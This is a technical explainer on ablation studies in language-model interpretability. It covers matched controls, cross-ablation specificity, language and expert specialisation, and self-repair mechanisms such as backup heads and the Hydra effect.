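The reported figures come only from the new problems, so picking the best of hundreds of options did not inflate them. Even if the two test runs had used unrelated problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the 13.1-point gain.

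| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Arithmetic | Yes/no questions | Sentence completion | Python problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 5.2 |

Each cell uses a set of heads chosen for that model and task. Some of the gains could individually be noise. SmolLM3's 1.6-point gain on Python, for example, is 8 problems out of 500. But all 12 changes are gains, which would be unlikely if removing heads made no real difference. Nguyen and colleagues caution that they have not established how much the choice of heads depends on the problems used to select them.

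Nguyen and colleagues use a tiny attention model with two tasks to show how training could leave a model with heads that make it worse at arithmetic. Both tasks include the same input, but one requires the model to ignore it and the other to multiply it by 2. That input doesn't identify the task, so training settles on multiplying by 1, which gives each task a squared error of 1. If a single head carries this input and nothing else, removing the head lowers the first task's error to 0 but raises the second's to 4, so the model is better overall with the head. They prove that training produces this arrangement in about four out of nine random starts. They do not claim that it explains the gains in the real models.

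Improvements after an ablation need a matched control as much as declines do. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ablated five heads in Pythia 1B that attend to the correct name in the indirect-object task. Accuracy rose by 7 points, but ablating five random heads from the same layers raised it by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0 over ten draws. The gain is only about one standard deviation above the random average, which is weak evidence that these heads in particular harm accuracy.

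The same heads helped when a second group of heads was missing. Ablating the second group alone lowered accuracy by 33 points, while ablating both groups lowered it by 53, so removing the supposedly harmful heads lowered accuracy by a further 20 points.

Accuracy can also rise without the model getting better at the task the researcher has in mind. Xu tested OLMoE, which preferred the correct name to the wrong one in 99.6 percent of cases but made the correct name its top prediction in only 58.6 percent. In most of its errors, the top prediction was some other word, such as a function word. Ablating one group of heads raised accuracy by 26 points. The model had almost no room to improve at choosing between the names, so almost all of the gain must have come from pushing those other words below the correct name.

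Removing a few heads can improve a model's accuracy, but removing more soon stops helping. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked heads in two models by their estimated Shapley values on code-completion tasks. Zeroing a few heads with extreme values, whether positive or negative, improved accuracy, which the paper tentatively attributes to competition between circuits. In the smaller model, accuracy at completing text strings collapsed when 100 heads with negative values were removed. Removing heads at random reduced it more gradually.

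### Naming a category after seeing the ranking

A researcher can nearly always see some pattern in a list of the most affected tokens, and one who tries enough descriptions will find one that fits. If each of 20 unrelated descriptions has a 5 percent chance of fitting well by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. Xu raises the same concern about testing many types of head until one has a large effect, and calls this practice a "fishing expedition".

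The remedy is the one Nguyen and colleagues used to choose heads. The researcher studies the ranking on one set of documents, writes a rule that a program can apply, and then tests the rule on a separate set. The split has to be by document, because if each set contains half of a long numbered list, a rule that fits only that list will seem to hold more generally.

The researcher should also apply the rule to random tokens from the new documents. The finding that 80 percent of L10H7's most helpful cases fit the copy-suppression rule would be impressive if 5 percent of random tokens fit it, but much less so if 60 percent did. The first of the three conditions alone is probably easy to meet, because many texts repeat words.

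A rule can pass this test and still be misdescribed, because two descriptions may pick out the same tokens in ordinary text. The researcher then needs examples on which the two descriptions disagree. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used such examples to test a group of heads that includes L10H7. In an earlier study, GPT-2 was given a false statement, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then had to complete the same sentence. Strengthening these heads made the model more likely to give the true answer, and the study concluded that they help it recall facts by suppressing false answers. Copy suppression predicts the same result, since the false answer is the one in the prompt. Campregher and colleagues therefore also used prompts that state the truth. The heads suppressed the correct answer in those prompts too, which copy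 suppression predicts and the fact-recall explanation does not.

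## Does the component serve one category or all of them?

Suppose ablating a set of neurons raises a model's loss on German by 0.30 nats. The neurons might serve German specifically, or they might do something the model needs for all text. To find out, researchers choose a set of components for each category of data, ablate each set in turn, and measure how much the loss rises on every category. The results form a *cross-ablation table*, like the one below, which uses invented numbers.

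| Components ablated | Loss gap on German | Loss gap on Python |
|---|---|---|
| Set chosen for German | 0.30 nats | 0.02 nats |
| Set chosen for Python | 0.03 nats | 0.25 nats |
| Random set | 0.01 nats | 0.02 nats |

*Specificity* is the degree to which an ablation harms one category more than others. The German set looks specific, but German may just be easier to damage, in which case any ablation would harm it most. The German row alone can't rule this out. Neurologists have the same problem with a patient who can still name objects but can no longer do arithmetic, since arithmetic may just be harder. They look for another patient with the opposite pattern, and call the pair a *double dissociation*. The table contains one, because the Python set harms Python more than German. This means German can't simply be easier to damage.

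A double dissociation covers only the categories tested, so ablating the German set might raise the loss on Dutch just as much. It also doesn't show that the model has two separate groups of neurons. Neurons might range smoothly from those that matter only for German to those that matter only for Python, with most in between. A researcher who picks the most extreme neurons at each end would then find a double dissociation even though there is no boundary. Researchers can roughly estimate how sharp the division is by enlarging both sets and measuring how quickly the specificity fades.

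### Choosing a fair control

The random set in the table is a matched control. It shows how much damage comes from removing that much of the network, regardless of what the removed parts do. Matching the control by layer also helps, because removing the same number of heads can do more damage at one depth than at another.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* shows how much a comparison with random removal can change the conclusion. When the model had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options, removing its 20 top-ranked components reduced accuracy to chance, while removing random components reduced it more gradually. When the model had to decide whether a term was jargon at all, both kinds of removal caused similar small declines, so the top-ranked components for that task seem to matter little more than any others.

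Another kind of control can detect skills that several tasks share. The jargon questions required the model to answer A or B, so a component might rank highly on them only because it helps with that format. To check this, the researchers put ordinary reading-comprehension questions into the same format. They found nine components that ranked in the top 50 for both medical and materials-science jargon but not for reading comprehension. The rankings are based on each component's direct contribution to the answer, so an ablation would still have to confirm them.

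A random set of components can be a weak control, because many components do little on any text. A set chosen for another category is a stronger control, because its components matter for at least some text. If ablating the German set raises loss on German text more than ablating the Python set does, the difference is better explained by the German set's components being specific to German than by their being important in general.

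### When equal damage looks unequal

Another problem with comparing one ablation across categories is that the same change in logits can change the loss by different amounts. If a model chooses between two tokens and an ablation always lowers the correct token's logit by 1, the effect on the loss depends on how confident the model was in that token beforehand.

| Probability of correct token, intact | Probability, ablated | Rise in loss | Rise as a share of intact loss |
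|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.3% | 0.017 nats | 170% |
| 90% | 76.8% | 0.16 nats | 151% |
| 50% | 26.9% | 0.62 nats | 89% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 0.93 nats | 41% |

When the correct token's logit falls by a small amount δ, the loss rises by about (1 − p)δ, where p is the token's original probability. A component that adds the same amount to the correct token's logit everywhere can therefore look highly specific to text where the model is uncertain, because its loss gap there can be 36 times as large as on text the model has nearly memorised.

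Dividing by the intact loss only reverses the order, so the component now looks most important on the nearly memorised text. Accuracy can also mislead, because an ablation changes the model's answer only where the correct option had a small lead. In this example, the model still ranks the correct token first when that token's probability starts at 99 or 90 percent.

One remedy is to compare different ablations on the same text. The starting probabilities are then identical, so they can't explain why ablating the German set harms predictions on German text more than ablating the Python set does. Another is to compare only tokens that the intact model predicted with similar confidence, such as German and Python tokens it gave probabilities between 40 and 60 percent.

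Researchers can also measure the change in the correct token's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which falls by exactly 1 in every row of the table. This measure works for a full vocabulary as well as for two tokens. But it gives the same weight to a fall from 99.99 to 99.97 percent as to a fall from 50 to 27 percent, although the first hardly affects the model's predictions. It is therefore more useful alongside the loss gap than in place of it.

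If the complete table is available, a single ratio can test for specificity:

$$R = \frac{\Delta(S_A, A)\;\Delta(S_B, B)}{\Delta(S_A, B)\;\Delta(S_B, A)}$$

Here Δ(S_A, B) is the loss gap on category B after ablating the set chosen for A. If each gap were just the strength of the ablation multiplied by the sensitivity of the category, the strengths and sensitivities would cancel and R would be 1. In the German and Python table, R is 125. The ratio is unreliable when the gaps in the denominator are close to zero and has no clear meaning when any of them are negative.

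### Circuits for six tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied cross-ablation to five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, a question about the colour of an object, and the easy and hard halves of a school science exam. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the 10 percent of components with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

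They set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks. The specificity gap for task A compares its own circuit with the circuits of the other tasks:

$$\text{specificity gap}(A) = \Delta(S_A, A) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta(S_B, A)$$

Here Δ is the drop in accuracy and n is the number of tasks. Every term uses the same test questions, so the starting accuracy is the same throughout. The researchers selected components with two variants of attribution patching, EAP-IG and RelP, which calculate the gradients differently.

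| Components | Selection method | Specificity gap | Median share of an example's components that belong to the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were therefore consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task. Neuron circuits were task-specific, but most neurons that mattered in one example did not matter in the others. Replacing the components with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern. The gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

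The near-zero gap for heads and blocks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ablations removed so much of each model. With EAP-IG, the addition circuit included all 28 MLP blocks in Llama 3.2 3B and 24 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. The other tasks' circuits also contained many of these blocks. A model without most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at nearly everything, so the researcher can't tell which circuit mattered more to which task. When the circuits were limited to the top 1 percent of components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models.

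The matched controls have a related problem. The researchers drew them from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. But the addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B includes 24 MLP blocks and leaves only two outside it, so it can't have a matched control. This affects the paper's evidence that such circuits matter more than random components, but not the specificity gap, which uses no random control.

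### Parts that every task uses

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads, L4H10, is an *attention sink*, meaning it puts most of its attention on the marker at the start of the text. On average, 76 percent of its attention went there and 10 percent went to the body of the prompt. Another shared head, L15H18, attended mostly to the parts of the prompt that the task required, including the digits in addition problems and the names in the indirect-object task.

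L4H10 appears in every circuit, which suggests it has a general role. A researcher who tested it only on addition could easily mistake it for an arithmetic head. The case study measured where the three heads attend, but not how much removing each one alone hurts the model's performance.

A component can also recur across all examples of a task without doing the difficult part. In Gemma 2 2B, researchers found 256 sparse-autoencoder features that recurred in the indirect-object task. Removing all of them left accuracy at 100 percent, but removing the most important features for each example lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

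### Neurons for four kinds of reasoning

A much larger study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026), found strong specialisation. The researchers tested whether tasks that use the same network in the human brain also use the same neurons in a language model. They used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning.

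Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers used attribution patching to select the 0.1 percent of neurons that contributed most to the right answer, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then always ran a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with their values on the other problem in the pair. A within-domain result might therefore involve neurons chosen for addition and tested on multiplication.

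| Domain | Its neurons, other tasks in the domain | Its neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 | 3.7 |

On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. The within-domain average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has the most tasks and therefore accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the within-domain and cross-domain drops was not statistically significant.

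Some tasks within a domain are also very similar. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are four kinds of problem, each written once in symbols and once in words, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template, so the neurons might respond partly to the format. Han and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that format explains everything. The same selection procedure found no clear separation among the three kinds of reasoning in GPT-2 small, which received the same prompts but couldn't solve the tasks. Tasks in the same domain also still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains after the researchers adjusted for prompt similarity. Both checks concern which neurons the tasks share, so they support the ablation result only indirectly.

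The researchers describe the models as modular, but the boundaries between domains may be gradual. In Qwen2.5 32B, they varied how many neurons they ablated.

| Share of neurons ablated | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points | 2.6 |

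This decline could come from neurons that range smoothly from specialised to general, or from a few sharply specialised groups surrounded by neurons that every domain uses. The table doesn't show which.

Han and colleagues also illustrate a double dissociation in free text. They asked Qwen2.5 32B how leaving a rubber band in a hot car would affect it. Setting the language neurons to zero produced an answer with grammatical mistakes but correct physics, while setting the physical-reasoning neurons to zero produced one with good grammar but wrong physics. This is a single example, and they had to ablate 5 percent of neurons for each domain to make the errors visible.

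### How far the two studies agree

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the size of the components. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons. Some may matter only for addition and others only for science questions, but ablating the block removes them all. A block can therefore serve many categories even if its neurons are specialised. Ablating neurons showed specificity in both studies, and Han and colleagues did not test heads or whole blocks.

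Studies disagree about how much ablating one task's neurons harms other tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, addition, the colour task and the two science tasks lost between 26 and 31 percent of their accuracy when another task's neuron circuit was ablated in Gemma 2 2B. This is far more than the 2.5 points that Han and colleagues found across domains. The Gemma circuits were proportionally larger, averaging about 0.9 percent of the model's neurons, but even ablating 1 percent of the neurons in Qwen2.5 32B lowered scores in other domains by only 6.2 points. Larger models might separate tasks more cleanly, though neither study tested models across the whole range of sizes.

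The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. The easy and hard science questions come from the same exam, and their neuron circuits overlap substantially. The six-task study treats the two sets as unrelated tasks, so the specificity gap shrinks when removing one set's circuit harms performance on the other. A study of domains would count that harm as evidence of specialisation.

The replacement method affects the size of the drops more than their pattern. Han and colleagues normally gave the neurons values from a problem with a different answer, which pushes the model towards that answer. When they used means or zeros instead in Qwen2.5 32B, the average within-domain drop shrank from 18.3 points to 4.5 and 5.0. The drop in other domains also shrank, to between 0.6 and 0.7 points, so the within-domain drop was still more than seven times as large. The 18-point drop therefore doesn't measure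 how much ability the model loses when those neurons merely stop carrying information.

### Neurons for one language

Cross-ablation tables for languages usually report perplexity. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang and colleagues (2024) recorded how often each neuron was active on text in each of several languages. They converted these rates into shares q that add up to 1 and calculated the entropy:

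$$H = -\sum_{\text{languages}} q_\ell \ln q_\ell$$

A low value means that the neuron's activity is concentrated in few languages. For example, a neuron active on 30 percent of German tokens and 1 percent of tokens in each of three other languages has an entropy of 0.40, compared with 1.39 for a neuron equally active on all four. Tang and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one language at a time in Llama 2, and perplexity generally rose most on that language.

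Perplexity increases are hard to compare between languages, because the same increase in loss adds ten times as much to a perplexity of 50 as to a perplexity of 5. Reporting perplexity ratios or loss differences avoids this problem.

Tokenisation also affects how losses compare across languages. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in Hindi, the same total rise in loss is a third as large per token in Hindi. Researchers can correct for this by comparing the total loss on each sentence and its translation.

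Later experiments disagree. Verma and colleagues' Hindi neurons mattered far more than random ones, while in Le and Li's exams the language-selective neurons mattered less. This may be partly because the experiments used different measures. Perplexity on Vietnamese depends on predicting Vietnamese words, whereas a multiple-choice exam requires the model to understand the question and produce a single letter. Neurons that mainly raise the probability of Vietnamese words could matter a lot for perplexity but very little for the exam.

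### Do experts specialise by domain?

Some models have parts built into their architecture that look specialised. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer has many small MLP networks, called experts, instead of one large one. A *router* sends each token to only a few of them, which saves computation. Researchers disagree about whether individual experts specialise in subjects such as code or medicine.

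Much of the evidence comes from recording which tokens the router sends to each expert. If the router never selects an expert on one category, such as German text, setting that expert's output to zero cannot change the loss on that category. Frequent selection is weaker evidence that the expert matters, because it might add very little to the residual stream, or the other experts' outputs might be enough to keep the loss low. Testing this requires ablating the expert. The researcher then has to decide whether the router may send the affected tokens to another expert, since a substitute could hide some of the increase in loss.

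Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks more than in broad subjects. They used a language model to describe what hundreds of experts do, based on the text where each expert adds most to the stream. One expert in OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer, promotes closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Another works mostly on patents and legal documents, which is closer to specialising in a subject.

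Herbst and colleagues tested the descriptions by writing new sentences in which a given expert should promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that raised that word's logit most. This is a low bar, because OLMoE sends each token to only eight experts. The comparison with sentences written for other experts is more informative. On those sentences, the router did not select the expert in 80 percent of cases. They present these results as causal, but they measured only what the experts receive and write directly to the output. They did not remove an expert to see whether the prediction got worse.

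Their numerical argument that experts specialise narrowly also has a weakness. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's distribution over clusters differed from its layer's average. In the late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as a sign of narrow specialisation. But merging clusters can never increase this difference, so using more clusters tends to produce a larger difference even for an expert with a broad subject.

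Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored each neuron inside the experts by how much it adds to the stream, including the weight the router gives its expert. For each kind of text, they selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer. In six models, two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 percent of the selected neurons, compared with 15 to 24 percent for samples from different domains.

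Part of this difference comes from routing, since a neuron can't score highly on text that never reaches its expert. When Zhou and colleagues adjusted for the number of tokens each expert received, the difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap was still 27 to 40 percentage points. Vocabulary doesn't explain most of the difference either, because at least 74 percent of it remained when they scored neurons only on a handful of tokens that occur in every domain. The model therefore uses different neurons for the same token in different contexts.

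The specialised neurons were spread unevenly over experts that also held neurons for other domains. Between 13 and 23 percent of experts, depending on the model, held 66 to 83 percent of the neurons exclusive to a given domain, and the router used these experts more for that domain than for others. This may explain why some researchers see domain preferences in routing while others find no clear division of experts by subject.

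The neurons selected depended on question format as well as subject. Neurons selected on multiple-choice questions overlapped by only 35 percent, on average, with those selected on open-ended tasks in the same domain. Neurons selected on two samples in the same format overlapped by more than 60 percent. If each subject in a study has its own question format, researchers could easily confuse specialisation in a format with specialisation in a subject.

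Zhou and colleagues also ran ablations, including one tested on WinoGrande, a set of two-choice commonsense questions on which guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. They zeroed the top 10 percent of neurons for multiple-choice chat text and compared the result with removing the same number of neurons while keeping those with high importance scores.

| Model | Intact | Same number removed, important neurons kept | Top chat neurons zeroed |
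|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 70.3% | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 75.1% | 74.2% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 74.7% | 74.4% | 65.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 73.2% | 73.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen1.5 | 65.6% | 66.0% | 51.8% |
| OLMoE | 67.7% | 67.4% | 52.8% |

Accuracy fell nearly to chance in four of the six models, so those models clearly depend on these neurons. But the control is weak because it spares every neuron that seems important. Removing a random 10 percent of neurons would be a stricter test. To show that the neurons serve chat text in particular, a researcher would also have to zero the top neurons for mathematics or code and find that accuracy on WinoGrande falls much less.

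## Why can removing an important component change little?

On the indirect-object task, three attention heads in GPT-2 small contribute heavily to predicting "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Ablating all three barely changes the prediction because later heads compensate for most of the missing contribution, an effect called self-repair.

### Name movers and their backups

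Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the model does this task. Some early heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this to steer attention away from "John". Three later heads, the *name movers*, then attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit. Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance as the correct name's logit minus the other name's. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name.

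They then replaced the name movers' outputs with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. These averages keep the grammar of the sentence but carry no information about which name to copy. The lead fell by only 5 percent.

To find out why, they measured the direct effects of the remaining heads in the ablated model. They called the eight heads that now raised the lead most *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied "John".

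Part of the repair comes from heads that work against the right answer. L10H7, the copy-suppression head described earlier, and a similar head, L11H10, normally lower the logit of "Mary" because the name movers are predicting it. Without the name movers, there is less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculated how much of the repair each later head provides:

$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

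Here x_c is head c's direct contribution to the lead in the intact model, and y_c is its contribution after the ablation. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39 percent. A head can count as repairing even if its contribution is still negative after the ablation. For example, if a suppressing head's contribution goes from −2.0 to −1.2 and a backup head's goes from 0.1 to 0.9, each change adds 0.8 to the lead.

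When the name movers copy a name, the suppressing heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less, so ablating the name movers reverses both effects. When McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", most backup heads behaved much as before, so these heads seem to respond to something other than the prediction itself.

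### Measuring self-repair

If no later part of the model responded to an ablation, the correct token's logit would change by exactly as much as the ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the observed change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and its replacement adds nothing. The expected change is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In other words, it is the expected drop minus the observed drop.

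The measure gives the net effect of later components, some of which may compensate for the missing head while others do worse because they relied on it. If the logit in this example fell by 0.8, the result would be −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call a negative result downstream breakage. A result of zero could mean that the later components didn't respond, or that repair and breakage cancelled out.

### The Hydra effect

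GPT-2's developers trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Wang and colleagues guessed that this had made the model robust to missing heads. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair, which they named the Hydra effect, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, it replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then compared every later layer's direct effect before and after this ablation. In the main example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP blocks that had been lowering the logit of the model's top prediction lowered it less.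 These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

Later attention layers contribute more of the repair when the ablation is early in the model than when it is late. After an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all the repair comes from the MLP blocks.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate the two mechanisms. A component produces x, which equals the input u, and a later component adds f:

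$$y = x + f$$

| Mechanism | f, intact | f, with x set to 0 | Output, intact | Output, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | u | u | u |

Ablating x changes nothing in either the erasure case or the backup case. The zero loss gap is accurate for erasure, where the output never depended on x, but it doesn't reflect x's role in the backup case, where x supplies the whole output in normal operation. The self-repair measure gives the same result for both, so a large value doesn't by itself show that the loss gap understates what the component does in the intact model.

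It is unclear why training would produce backups for failures that never happen in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can work without it.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also happens outside narrow tasks. They ablated single attention heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text per model. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where their direct effects were largest. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely, even for one head. On some tokens it was near zero, and on others it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

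Part of the repair needs no response from any head or neuron. Before the final step, the model normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head's output often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything that remains becomes larger:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

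Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2 percent rescaling offsets more than half of the expected drop of 0.5.

How often ablating a head shortens the residual stream depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia 160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, resample ablation shortened the stream in 91 percent of cases, mean ablation in 99 percent and zero ablation in 100 percent. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, averaged over many layers, normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. They call this a rough indication because the fractions for individual tokens are often extreme.

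This kind of repair may restore the loss less than it restores the logit, because the loss depends only on differences between logits. If the closest competing token in the example had a logit of 14 and the head didn't affect it, rescaling would raise both logits. The correct token's lead would fall from 1.00 to 0.51, almost as much as without rescaling.

Neurons in the last MLP block do some of the remaining repair. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*. A few neurons can have large effects. For one head in Llama 7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. Different neurons do this on different text, so a researcher can't expect to stop self-repair by disabling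 a fixed set of neurons.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest a broader explanation, which they call speculative. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest may do it and signal that it is done. If that head is removed, there is no signal, so a later head does the job. The backup name movers are consistent with this explanation, since they copy names in some ordinary text. But heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to have such backups.

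### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one. In their account, many later components counteract a signal in the intact model. When an ablation weakens the signal, they counteract it less, which looks like compensation.

In one experiment, four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. Each model's score was how far the logits for the right verdict exceeded those for the wrong one. In each model, much of the verdict depended on a *core* of one or two neurons. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the score.

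Ahmad and colleagues describe any replacement for a core neuron's activation as a dose of its true-or-false signal. If the activation is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, replacing it with v gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

The dose is +1 for the intact model, 0 for the midpoint between the two activations, and −1 for the partner's activation. The doses below are for two invented pairs of statements.

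| Replacement | Dose if a = 6 and a′ = 2 | Dose if a = 6 and a′ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Mean over all statements (5) | +0.5 | −1 |
| Partner's activation | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | −11 |

In the first pair, mean ablation leaves half of the signal in place, while zero ablation goes past the partner's value and pushes towards the wrong verdict. The same two ablations give completely different doses in the second pair. A researcher who applies one ablation to a whole dataset therefore mixes many doses. In the real data, mean ablation sometimes gave doses as far from zero as 5.1.

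Next, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to several doses and measured what later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. They did this by giving each direction the value it takes on the partner statement under a matching dose, then recording how much the score fell. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contribution of direction r roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

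Here own_r is the contribution at dose 0, and γ_r measures how the contribution changes with the core's signal. A *counterweight* has a negative slope, so it contributes more as the signal weakens. A *relay* has a positive slope and passes the signal on. For example, one neuron in Mistral 7B has a baseline of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. It lowers the score by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 at dose 0, and has almost no effect at dose −1. This neuron therefore appears to compensate when the core's signal weakens, although it is only pushing less hard against the right verdict.

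Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. A line can fit poorly even when its slope is reliable. In the simplest version, which used one baseline for both true and false statements, the line explained only 7 percent of the variance for one of the 68. A separate baseline for each kind of statement improved the typical fit considerably. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two new doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The new doses lay between the old ones, so this shows that the response is smooth but not that a straight line fits better than every other smooth curve.

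Not every counterweight opposes the right answer in the intact model. Another Mistral neuron has a baseline of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093. It contributes almost nothing normally and 0.095 when the core's signal is gone, so it would look like a dormant backup in an ordinary ablation study. In Ahmad and colleagues' account, two influences on the neuron cancel out until the ablation removes one of them. At intermediate doses, a dormant backup should stay near zero until the signal is weak enough to switch it on, whereas in their account this neuron's contribution should grow steadily as the signal weakens.

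The same approach partly explains the original case in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues varied the output of two name movers and examined ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all of these were counterweights. They included five of the seven backup heads. L10H7 had the steepest slope, about seven times the next largest. The number of heads that follow the law depends somewhat on the analysis, falling to five when the intact dose is left out and rising to ten with different reference values.

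### How far the two accounts agree

In both accounts, later components compensate because their input has changed, so neither requires a mechanism for repairing damage. The copy-suppressing heads and erasing neurons in the earlier studies also fit the description of a counterweight, since they oppose a prediction before any ablation.

The figures for normalisation measure different things, although they look contradictory. Ahmad and colleagues studied one prominent neuron in each of three models and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in a later neuron's contribution. They replaced the core's activation with another value, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. They accept that deleting a component tends to shorten the stream, so their result doesn't rule out the larger effect that Rushing and Nanda found.

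The remaining disagreement is over whether one rule covers most self-repair. The chat-model evidence comes from one true-or-false task and a single answer token, and the researchers selected directions linked to words about truth and falsehood. With only two possible verdicts, all later components can share one scale of doses. Language identity has many possible values, so replacing a German signal with an English one could be a large dose for one later component and a small one for another. Ahmad and colleagues also say they haven't ruled out components that become active only after an ablation.

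### When the information is still there

An ablation can also have little effect because it didn't remove the target information. Suppose a layer stores the same value y in two places, (y, y), and a probe learns to read the first. Deleting the first leaves (0, y). The original probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second place, and so can the rest of the model.

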